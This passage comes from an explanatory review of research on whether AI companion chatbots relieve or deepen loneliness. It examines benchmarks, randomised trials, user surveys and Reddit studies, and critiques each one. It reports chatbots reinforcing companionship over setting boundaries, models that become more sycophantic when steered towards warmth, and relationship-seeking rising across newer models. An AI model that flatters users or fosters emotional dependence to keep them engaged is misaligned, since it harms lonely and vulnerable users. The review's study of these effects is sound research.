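| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 51,275 alarms (2.6%) are correct. OpenAI makes the same point about rare diseases, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most about one in 740 users who aren't attached. But on a companion app where 10% of users were attached, two-thirds of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

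How much false alarms matter depends on how the company responds to them. It may be acceptable to suggest a break to 37 people who don't need one for each person who does, but locking their accounts would not be. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses require stronger evidence, and that a detector alone should never justify a drastic one.

The detector would also make a bad counter. It flags 5.1% of users, 34 times the true share. A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for this:

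true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, the formula gives back 0.15%. But if the company believes the false-alarm rate is 4.9% rather than 5%, it will estimate that 0.27% of users are attached, and if it believes the rate is 5.1%, it will estimate 0.03%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point can therefore nearly double the estimate or cut it by almost four-fifths.

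If OpenAI's detector flagged 0.15% of users, it must be far stricter than the one in this example, whose false alarms alone would exceed that share. Stricter detectors tend to miss more true cases, so the real number could be higher or lower. OpenAI published no error rates with its estimate and warned that the figure might change materially as its methods improved. The 1.2 million figure is best treated as a rough indication that even a very small share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. It can't reliably show whether attachment is growing, because a change in the detector could easily affect the count more than a change in users' attachment.

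### Benchmarks for companion-like replies

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) presents a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models, made at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The researchers took 53 personal accounts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and identified behaviours such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. They then had three language models write 368 prompts showing these behaviours. In one, a grateful user tells the chatbot that nobody else truly understands them.

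The tested model replies once to each prompt, and a second model, Qwen-3, rates the reply as low, medium or high on several traits. Four traits reinforce companionship: excessive agreement, human-like expressions of feeling, attempts to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people. Four others set boundaries, for example by pointing the user to friends or professionals or refusing a human role. Gemma-3 told the grateful user that the message brightened its day "in a manner of speaking". Claude Sonnet 4 also expressed pleasure, but encouraged the user to look after human relationships too.

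All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested reinforced companionship more than they set boundaries, Gemma-3 most and Phi-4 least. They rarely presented themselves as better than people. Kaffee and colleagues worry that boundaries weaken when users are most vulnerable. Claude fits that pattern, because it resisted romance well but set few boundaries with users who were lonely or struggling. OpenAI's o3-mini fits it less well, because it set more boundaries with those users. Newer models have replaced all four, so the ranking is weak evidence about current chatbots.

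INTIMA's scores also depend heavily on the judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) reports a study that rated the same traits by majority vote among three model judges. All three gave different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases, which is reassuring, though models can share a bias. Clinicians don't fully agree on what a good reply is either. When OpenAI had them assess replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. A warm answer to a lonely person may count as reinforcement on INTIMA but as good support to a psychologist, and no one can tell from a single reply which it will be for that user.

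## Randomised trials of companion chatbots

A randomised trial avoids self-selection by assigning people to conditions by chance. If the groups are large, they start out much alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the condition.

Researchers often give results in standard deviations (SD) so that readers can compare results from questionnaires with different scales. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.1 SD moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. That change is too small to notice in one person, but it could matter across millions of users.

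### Relief over minutes and days

Companion chatbots show their best results in short experiments. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026) found that a short conversation with a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to an assistant designed for tasks, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

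They also ran a week-long experiment with about 1,100 people, who rated their loneliness each day on a scale from 1 to 100. One group talked every day to a companion the researchers had built, and the others did not. The researchers reported in the Greek newspaper To Vima that loneliness among the companion's users fell by an average of 16 points. That is a large fall, but rating one's loneliness every day may also change it, so the companion's effect is the difference between this fall and any fall in the other group.

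The team argues that companions relieve loneliness by making people feel heard, meaning that the chatbot seems to take in what they say with attention, empathy and respect. One good reply can produce that feeling, but loneliness over months may depend more on other things, such as whether anyone would notice if you didn't come home. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the researchers claim only that companions relieve momentary loneliness over a day or a week.

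### Two or three weeks of conversation

Li and colleagues, at the University of British Columbia (UBC), assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities on Discord, a chat app, for two weeks. Some texted with Sam, a chatbot the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. Others texted with a first-year student they didn't know, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry.

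Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with the chatbot Sam than after journaling, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). But two weeks later, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely than before. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that Sam's users ended up as lonely as the journal writers. Students with a human partner were also the most likely to keep up the routine after the study, followed by Sam's users and then the journal writers.

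Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but its users did less well, which suggests that empathic replies aren't enough to reduce loneliness. One possible reason is that a fellow student can become a friend, introduce you to other people or join you for lunch. De Freitas notes that the human pairs had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The trial therefore can't isolate the difference between human and artificial conversation. It is more useful to a university deciding whether to offer new students a chatbot or pair them with each other.

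In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 American adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either texting with the companion app Replika or playing the New York Times word games Wordle, Connections and the Mini Crossword. Participants uploaded time-stamped screenshots as proof. Fifteen per cent dropped out, slightly more of them from the word-game group.

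Loneliness, social health and perceived effects on relationships did not differ significantly between the groups. Social health here is a questionnaire score for satisfaction with one's friends, family and daily life. With 78 people left in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.45 SD or larger. Guingrich and Graziano could therefore have missed an effect of Replika several times as large as those in the bigger trials.

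They did find one difference. After one and two weeks, Replika users scored higher on the "desire to socially connect", at about 1.9 out of 5 against 1.5 in the word-game group, but the difference had gone by day 21. The questionnaire asked people whether they wanted or needed support, company or someone to talk to "right now". Guingrich and Graziano interpret the score as a wish to connect with other people, which would count in Replika's favour, but someone who has just become lonelier might also say yes.

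Participants who wanted company most at the start tended to attribute more human qualities to Replika, such as feelings and consciousness (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more human also reported that it had affected their social lives more (0.52), usually for the better. Guingrich and Graziano propose that seeing a chatbot as human allows it to affect relationships with people. However, scores on the social health questionnaire did not follow this pattern. People who attributed a mind to the word games also reported larger social effects from playing them (0.33), so part of the 0.52 correlation may come from a habit of giving high ratings.

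Four weeks after the trial, the researchers contacted participants again to find out whether Replika had been habit-forming, and 65 people from each group replied. Fourteen of the Replika users (22%) had kept using it after the trial, while 40 of the word-game players (62%) had kept playing. This is reassuring about the typical person who tries a companion at a researcher's request. But continued use isn't the same as emotional dependence, since most people who play Wordle daily could miss a day without distress. Any emotional dependence would be among the six Replika users who were still using it at the follow-up.

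### Effects on time with other people

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, ran a much larger trial in France. It had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The researchers asked half of them to have at least one personal conversation a day, for 28 days, with a generative AI tool of their choice. The other half carried on as usual, which for some included using AI.

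Participants who had the daily conversations ended up lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, and reported more depressed feelings. They also ate more dinners alone and, by Osmonbekov's account, spent less time with friends and family in person. Yet they rated their AI conversations as pleasant, and gave them higher ratings than the control group did. An app developer relying on these ratings would have concluded that the conversations were going well.

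Fréget and colleagues describe the direction of the effects as "consistently adverse", but the effects could still be small. According to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the researchers expected about 8,000 people to finish, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 SD. If all 12,365 finished, they could detect an effect of about 0.05 SD, which would move an average person up by two percentiles on a loneliness scale. The researchers measured depression with a question about the previous day, so the result doesn't mean that chatbots caused clinical depression.

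The participants knew which group they were in, and those who suspected that chatbots were bad for them may have rated their lives more harshly. This is less likely to explain the increase in dinners eaten alone, because people can remember whether they ate alone more easily than they can judge how lonely they have been. The researchers relied on participants' own records of how often they talked to an AI and never saw the conversations. They also planned for a fifth of participants to drop out, and the results could mislead if different kinds of people left each group.

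A brief daily conversation takes too little time to keep people from seeing their friends. Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, which leaves people slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody. People who have talked a problem through with a chatbot may also feel less need to call a friend about it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested the effect of giving up AI assistants. They asked 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop using AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and in-person contact rose by 0.18 SD more. Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone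 could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

These people were not companion users. For 84% of them, productivity was the most frequent reason to use ChatGPT, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Without ChatGPT, some asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. A chatbot might therefore displace human contact even when people don't spend time with it as a companion, by answering small questions they used to ask each other.

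One weakness of the trial is that only 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 26% of the one-day group, perhaps because the first group could earn $80 for abstaining and the second $5.71. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this difference. A harder problem is that participants knew they were giving up AI. Someone who agrees to go two weeks without it may decide to see more of their friends, in which case some of the benefit came from that decision rather than from avoiding AI.

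The reduction in loneliness was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account longer, but not for those who spent more time on it each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long-term users have built AI into more of their routines. If so, trials that introduce people to a chatbot for a few weeks could miss effects that take a year or more to develop.

### Voice, topic and heavy use

A chatbot's effects might also depend on how it sounds and what people discuss with it. Fang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also randomly assigned each participant to talk about anything they liked, a set personal topic, or a set impersonal one such as how historical events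 shaped modern technology. The combinations made nine groups.

Every group used the chatbot, so the trial had no comparison group without it. Participants became very slightly less lonely over the month and also socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

In the first version of the results, from March 2025, people who used either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who used text. The mixed result for personal topics, with slightly more loneliness but less dependence, comes from the same version. All these effects were small, and the analysis adjusted for how long each person talked, which weakens the protection that randomisation gives. The text group averaged 4.4 minutes a day and the engaging-voice group 6.2, so at six minutes a day the analysis compares above-average text users with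 typical voice users. These people may differ in ways that randomisation would otherwise have balanced.

The researchers revised their analysis in October 2025 and no longer found significant effects of the assigned voice or topic. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that a voice protects people from dependence, or that personal conversation makes them lonelier.

The trial's most quoted result is a correlation. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the month, socialised less, and had more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The association was strongest for dependence. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum. A break-up in the second week, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to ChatGPT.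 The correlation therefore can't establish that limiting people's time would help them.

Participants also used the chatbot for an average of only 5.3 minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, which is less than many people spend on a companion app. About 70% of participants had never used a companion chatbot before.

### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was, which is closer to what defines a companion. A relationship-seeking chatbot invites a personal bond through warmth, humour, claims of feeling and interest in the user.

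They did this with a steering vector. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Changing these numbers while the model is running changes what it writes. Kirk and colleagues made the change with this formula:

h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state at one layer, v is a list of the same length that points in the direction of relationship-seeking, and λ sets how much of v is added to h. If h begins 0.2, 1.0, −0.5 and v begins 0.4, −0.2, 0.1, then with λ = 0.5 the new state begins 0.4, 0.9, −0.45, and the later layers continue from there. The model behaves normally when λ is 0, becomes warmer when λ is positive, and becomes colder and more formal when λ is negative.

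To find v, the researchers collected about 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a detached one. They then adjusted v until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made detached replies more likely. They applied v to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, at five settings of λ from −1 to +1. In a separate test, 297 people rated how relationship-seeking the replies were, and their ratings rose steadily with λ.

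Written instructions can also make a chatbot warm or cold, but a user can undo them by asking it to behave differently. When Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, prompted models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models hardly moved. But steering a model to be more relationship-seeking also made it much more sycophantic. Some of the effects could come from flattery, which the trial can't separate from warmth.

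For the main trial, the researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to match the census on age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person one version of the chatbot to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% completed the final session, and dropout did not differ between the groups. Memory made little difference to most outcomes, perhaps because relationship-seeking versions seemed to remember people even when they couldn't.

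The table compares the groups with a positive λ to those with a negative λ. The first six outcomes use scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference with relationship-seeking | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | None in the difference |
| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking |
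| Felt understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with relationship-seeking |
| Relied on the AI | +2.7 | No clear widening of the difference |
| Intended to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured before and after |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | Measured before and after |
| Social health | +0.04 SD (not significant) | Measured before and after |

People liked moderately relationship-seeking versions best, with a peak at about λ = 0.5, and became most attached to them. At λ = 1, the chatbot's displays of emotion and claims of lived experience seem to have put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was rising. The median 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28, already fairly close to the level people liked best.

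People found the relationship-seeking versions a little less engaging each session, but slowly came to like the cold ones more. In an older study that Guingrich and Graziano describe, 118 people had seven conversations with a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks and also gradually felt less drawn to it. Developers who train a model on ratings of single conversations would miss this decline and overestimate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot after a month.

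Attachment, by contrast, increased. As the study went on, people became sadder about the end of each week's conversations, and most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access to the chatbot. Some of that sadness may have been regret at the end of a paid study that 93% of participants said they had enjoyed. But the study was ending for every group, so this can't easily explain why the relationship-seeking versions left people sadder than the others did.

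After the last survey, participants could finish or stay on, unpaid, to say goodbye to their chatbot. The 44 per cent who stayed had reported more sadness about parting than those who left (66 against 36 out of 100). The moderately relationship-seeking version received the most goodbyes, but the coldest versions also received a fair number, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not differ significantly on average.

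Kirk and colleagues looked for people whose wanting of the chatbot had diverged from their liking of it, meaning that they liked it less over the month but grew sadder about being separated from it. They found this pattern in 23% of participants. It was more common among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot, with about one extra case for every 11 people compared with those who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

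The researchers call this pattern a signal that dependency may be forming. That label is rather strong, because they classified people only by the direction of each change, so someone whose liking fell slightly could fit the pattern. The pattern is also not evidence of lost sleep or neglected friends. A stated intention to seek AI companionship may not lead to much use either, given how few of Guingrich and Graziano's participants kept using Replika. Guingrich and Graziano also summarise a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, in which 149 people either used chatbots for emotional conversations or carried on as normal. The chatbot users became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

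Relationship-seeking had almost no effect on well-being. The estimated average effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of about 0.05 SD in either direction. Immediately after a conversation, people felt better by 2.5 points out of 100 more with a relationship-seeking version than with a relationship-avoiding one, but this benefit shrank over the month. Emotional topics left people's emotional health 0.06 SD lower than political ones. This difference may not mean that emotional conversations did harm, because people who had them were no worse off than 1,506 others who had talked to the chatbot only once, while those who discussed politics were slightly better off. This last comparison is less reliable because people were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them.

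Relationship-seeking also moved participants' view of the chatbot 14 points from "tool" towards "friend", and raised their belief that AI systems are really conscious by about five points. Most still thought AI was not conscious.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | People and length | Compared with | Loneliness or social health |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | About 1,100 adults, one week | No companion | Less lonely |
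| Li and colleagues | 296 new students, two weeks | A journal or a human peer | As lonely as with a journal, lonelier than with a peer |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, three weeks | Word games | No detectable difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults, four weeks | Usual habits | Lonelier |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | Other voices and topics | No reliable difference |
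| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults, four weeks | A colder chatbot | No detectable difference |

Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers measured the effects. Li and colleagues found that the same chatbot, with the same students, improved mood on the day but left loneliness unchanged after two weeks. Kirk and colleagues also found a better mood after a conversation but no lasting gain. Since the people and the chatbot stayed the same, neither can explain the difference between the short-term and longer-term results. De Freitas and colleagues' finding of relief within minutes is therefore compatible with the French finding of greater loneliness after four weeks.

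The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. A companion looks good compared with a YouTube video but poor compared with a person who might become a friend. Fang and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots with other chatbots, so their trials can't show whether people would have been better off with none. If every version in Kirk's trial had made people slightly lonelier, the difference between warm and cold versions would still have been close to zero. The French comparison with usual habits is more relevant to a policy on whether to allow companions, while Kirk's is more relevant to a company deciding how warm to make its product.

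Some longer studies have had better results. De Freitas cites a six-week study of college students in which a companion designed for wellness improved emotional and general well-being compared with not having the app. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that after one, three and five months, loneliness had fallen further among severely lonely Chinese students who used Replika than among students who relied on standard psychological support. If students were not randomly assigned to use Replika, the more motivated ones may have chosen it, but the result fits the compensation hypothesis.

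The French participants came from a general panel, and many presumably had friends they saw regularly. Daily chatbot conversations could leave these people worse off while helping the few with no social life, and an average across all participants would combine the two effects. To test this, researchers would need to recruit enough severely lonely people to analyse them separately, and follow them for months.

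Trial participants are also told to use a companion rather than choosing to. Someone who opens Replika after a bad day wants to talk, while a trial participant must find something personal to say every evening, even when they don't feel like it. Assigned conversations might therefore help less than chosen ones. They could also do less harm, because researchers set the topics or the minimum time, and participants who dislike the chatbot can stop without losing anything they care about.

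### What the averages can hide

A companion can harm some of its users even if its average effect is near zero. Suppose a companion with ten million users makes 2% of them, or 200,000 people, lonelier by a full standard deviation, which is a serious change, and has no effect on the rest. Average loneliness would then rise by 0.02 SD, which even the French trial would probably not detect.

Severe but rare reactions are even harder to detect. If 1% of people became seriously attached to Replika within three weeks, there would be a 46% chance of finding no cases among the 78 people who completed Guingrich and Graziano's Replika condition. If heightened attachment affected 0.15% of participants, which is OpenAI's rough estimate for its weekly users, a trial of 981 people would include one or two cases on average.

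Researchers can study vulnerable people separately, but small groups limit what they can find. Guingrich and Graziano identified 31 Replika users who had more mental health problems, more loneliness and lower self-esteem than the other 47. The two groups reported similar effects on their social lives. With so few people, this result rules out only a large difference between the groups' averages, and a single person in crisis would hardly change an average.

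None of the six trials assigned participants to a romance with a chatbot, although another team has tested a dating simulation. Participants in the six trials were typically paid to talk for five or ten minutes a day to a chatbot they had not chosen, and knew the study would end. Guingrich and Graziano asked theirs, for security reasons, not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifiable, but confiding is a large part of what attached users do. A month of such conversations is a poor model of a relationship with a character that someone has named, paid for and talked to every night for two years.

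The trials may therefore underestimate both the comfort and the harm that companions bring to their most devoted users. Kirk and colleagues found growing sadness about separation after only about 20 short conversations with an experimental chatbot. It is unknown whether such attachment would keep deepening over a relationship lasting years or settle down as the novelty wears off.

Researchers can't ethically or practically assign people to fall in love with a chatbot. They could instead copy Zhao and colleagues and pay existing companion users to take a break. If those users saw more of their friends and felt better, that would be good evidence that the chatbot had been displacing time with friends. If they felt worse, the result would be harder to interpret, because losing a companion can hurt even if it wasn't helping. Researchers would have to follow them long enough to tell temporary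 distress from a lasting loss of support.

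## Surveys and chat logs of people who already use companions

The trials mostly leave out people who chose a companion for themselves and have talked to it for months or years. Surveys and chat logs can cover them, but self-selection makes the results hard to interpret. If companion users are unhappier than other people, their unhappiness may have led them to use a companion (reverse causation).

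### Companionship on Character.AI

The fullest survey is Stanford University's *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), published in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recruited American users of Character.AI through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to have used Character.AI for over a month and talked to at least three characters, which excluded people who quickly gave up. Of the 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 qualified and 1,131 finished the survey. Half had used Character.AI for more than a year, and nearly 60% were in a romantic relationship.

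Participants could earn another $20 by donating their chats. They exported the conversations with a browser extension, chose which ones to share and could remove sensitive passages first. 237 people donated 4,664 sessions containing 464,687 messages, an average of nearly 2,000 each. Donors were more often single than the other participants, had lower well-being and were more willing to tell chatbots about themselves. The researchers adjusted for differences between donors and non-donors, but they could not account for what was in the conversations that donors held back.

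The researchers identified companionship in three ways and got very different answers. The last column shows how much lower well-being was among people who used chatbots for companionship, after adjusting for age, gender, relationship status and intensity of chatbot use. For the donated chats, it shows the difference in well-being associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of companionship sessions.

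| Sign of companionship | Share of people | Difference in well-being |
|---|---|---|
| Named it as their main purpose | 11.8% | −0.48 |
| Described their chatbots as friends, partners or similar | 51.0% | −0.32 |
| Had at least one companionship session in their donated chats | 92.9% of donors | −0.27 |

The 11.8% is probably too low because participants had to choose a single main purpose. Someone who came for entertainment but had grown fond of one character would answer "entertainment". More than half of those who chose entertainment also used terms such as "friend" or "emotional support" to describe their chatbots.

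The 92.9%, however, is a poor estimate of how many people have a companion. Donors shared about 20 sessions each on average, and a single qualifying session was enough for a donor to be counted. A language model also judged the sessions from summaries, and it can be hard to tell a user's feelings from a character's. The researchers found emotional and social support in 80.3% of sessions and romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%. But one of their examples of emotional support is a user asking a wise being for help with carrying on a legacy during a conflict, which sounds like part of a fantasy story. Even the 51.0% may be inflated, because the survey question suggested "friend" and "partner", alongside "system" and "tool".

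### Well-being and close friends

People who used Character.AI for companionship had lower well-being on all three measures. The largest difference (0.48) was about the same as the difference between single people and people in relationships (0.47) in the same analysis.

Zhang and colleagues measured well-being by averaging answers to six questions, on life satisfaction, positive feelings, negative feelings, loneliness, support from others and belonging. Half of these are about social life, so people who come to Character.AI because they lack company will tend to score badly before they start using it. A survey taken at one time can't show how much of the difference in well-being existed before people started using the app, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't establish cause.

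They also report that the link between companionship and low well-being was stronger among intense users, though heavy companion users were about as happy as light ones. The link was stronger because a one-unit increase in intensity went with well-being 0.30 higher among people with other main purposes, but with almost no difference among those who came mainly for companionship (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). The intensity scale also includes pride in using chatbots and regret if they disappeared, so it partly measures enthusiasm.

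More worryingly, among people who came mainly for companionship, those more willing to confide in chatbots had clearly lower well-being, while in the rest of the sample they had slightly higher well-being. Confiding might make companion users feel worse, but unhappy people also have more to confide. Of the most personal disclosures in the donated chats, 60.8% concerned emotional distress and 18.0% suicidal thoughts. Neither the self-disclosure result nor the intensity result was significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their chatbots.

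The survey measured people's social networks by how many relatives and friends they could talk to about private matters. People with smaller networks were more likely to name companionship as their main purpose for using the chatbot, by about three percentage points for each standard deviation decrease in network size. This supports the first half of the compensation hypothesis, that people with few friends turn to companions for company.

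There was less support for the second half, that companions then make up for the missing friends. If it were true, the link between companionship use and well-being should be more favourable for isolated users than for sociable ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the difference in well-being was about the same whatever the size of a person's network, and further tests also suggested that network size made no real difference. But only about 133 people named companionship as their main purpose, and few of them can have been severely isolated, so a benefit confined to the loneliest users would be hard to detect.

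Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the university's own account of the study, reports that intense use was associated with poor well-being among people with small networks. The paper's figures show the opposite. A one-unit increase in intensity was associated with well-being about 0.36 higher for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, but only 0.14 higher for those whose networks were one standard deviation larger.

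Zhang and colleagues interpret the same figures as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of having friends. The figures fit equally well with the idea that chatbots help most when people have few friends. Diyi Yang, who led the research, also says in the Stanford HAI article that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but a single survey can't show that anyone's loneliness changed.

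### A few emotional users of ChatGPT

OpenAI can study its users' conversations without asking for donations, so its sample doesn't depend on who volunteers. Phang and colleagues used their classifiers on more than three million ChatGPT conversations from late 2024 onwards. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. They counted anyone who ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on any day as a power user for the rest of the study.

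About 6,000 of these power users spoke mainly English. For most of them, any given sign of emotional use appeared rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so the people who most often sought support weren't necessarily the ones ChatGPT most often called by pet names.

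This group consisted of heavy voice users, so emotional use is probably even more concentrated among ChatGPT users as a whole. In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text.

Phang and colleagues also followed the power users over about three months. Among those with at least 14 days of use, most signs of emotion stayed level or became less common, but a small minority of users showed them increasingly often. So attachment doesn't seem to grow steadily in everyone who talks to ChatGPT a lot. The researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in these users' lives, such as a divorce, caused the increase.

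They also received 4,076 responses to a short survey. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend, even among power users, who were slightly more likely than others to do so and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality. Among the roughly 400 respondents whose conversations the researchers had also classified, those who called ChatGPT a friend showed more affection and sought more support. This is evidence that the classifiers detect something real, although people chose whether to answer the survey.

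### Reddit users before and after Replika

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, looked for stronger evidence of cause and effect by comparing what Replika users wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They identified 3,451 active users by searching the largest such forum for people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep".

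The study compared companion users with three other groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini; people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa; and people who posted about films or cute animals and not about AI. It used matching and difference-in-differences, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose half of the Replika users had written about depression before they started using it, compared with a tenth of other Reddit users. The table shows the share of each group's posts that express loneliness.

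| Earlier posts | Replika users, before and after | Other users, before and after | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned depression | 10%, then 13% | 10%, then 11% | 2 points |
| Did not mention depression | 2%, then 3% | 2%, then 2% | 1 point |

If everyone posts equally often, loneliness appears in 8% of Replika users' posts and 2.9% of other people's in the second year, a gap of about five percentage points. Most of that gap comes from existing differences between people who take up Replika and people who don't. Matching accounts for these differences by comparing Replika users only with people who wrote in a similar way beforehand, so each row of the table is a separate comparison. Difference-in-differences then subtracts the other users' change from the Replika users' change, which removes anything that affected everyone, such as a gloomy winter. The estimated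 effect is two points in the first row and one in the second, which averages to 1.5 because each row contains half of the Replika users.

The real study matched people on much more than depression. The researchers used each person's posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress to estimate how likely that person was to use Replika, then compared people with similar probabilities. This left 1,984 Replika users and 5,657 to 6,770 people in each comparison group.

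The next table gives the difference-in-differences results in percentage points. The first five rows cover the share of posts that classifiers flagged, and the last row covers the share of words about relationships with other people.

| Language | Compared with users of ChatGPT and similar | Compared with voice-assistant users | Compared with other Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
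| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Anxiety | +0.68 | +0.28 (not significant) | +0.54 |
| Stress | +0.65 | +1.35 | +2.12 |
| Focus on other people | +0.48 | +0.74 | +0.76 |

For every thousand posts, Replika users wrote roughly four to six more that sounded lonely and six to fourteen more that sounded suicidal than the matched groups' changes would predict. Such posts are rare, so small differences like these look large as percentages. In a separate comparison of the matched groups, lonely language was 63–106% more common among Replika users.

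Other results were more favourable or inconsistent. Yuan and colleagues treat the increased focus on other people as a benefit. Replika users' grief-related words took on a more pleasant tone relative to two of the comparison groups, which the researchers interpret as a sign that users were working through difficult emotions. After starting Replika, users posted more often than voice-assistant users but less often than the other two groups.

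Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes the work as one of the first causal, long-term studies of its kind. But matching accounts only for differences that researchers can observe beforehand, and difference-in-differences assumes that without Replika both groups would have changed in the same way. A man whose wife leaves him in March might download Replika in April and write about being lonely all summer. If his match on Reddit wrote as he did until March but is still married, the man's loneliness would be counted as an effect of Replika. Many of the people Yuan and colleagues interviewed had turned to a companion during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown.

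A simpler problem is that the researchers collected people's entire Reddit histories, which presumably include their posts in the Replika forums. People there discuss loneliness and relationships all the time, so joining in could change someone's language without changing how they feel. The loneliness classifier detects words and short phrases typical of a forum for lonely people, so it might well flag a post about how Replika made its author less lonely.

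### How relationships begin and deepen

Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 companion users recruited through online communities and interpreted their accounts with Knapp's model, a theory of the stages through which human relationships develop. Many users began out of curiosity or because friends used a companion, often when they were lonely. Some then gave the chatbot a personality that reflected what they were missing. One participant whose girlfriend had died chose a celebrity character on Character.AI who resembled her. In the last stage, people confided in the companion daily and dreaded losing it.

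One man had run out of things to say to a friend, so he rehearsed with the fictional character most like her and found that it helped him organize his thoughts. Another participant, a young woman, said Replika had taught her not to rush into decisions. She also said she no longer saw the need for friends, because "Replika is enough for me". She had tried to put human contact first, but kept ending up in bed, chatting. Her answers to a questionnaire about benefits might have suggested that Replika helped her, but her answers to one about friendship would have suggested the opposite.

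Some participants also faced disapproval from friends and family, which suggests another way companions could isolate people. A user who expects mockery from friends and family may start to avoid them, even if chatting with the companion takes up little time.

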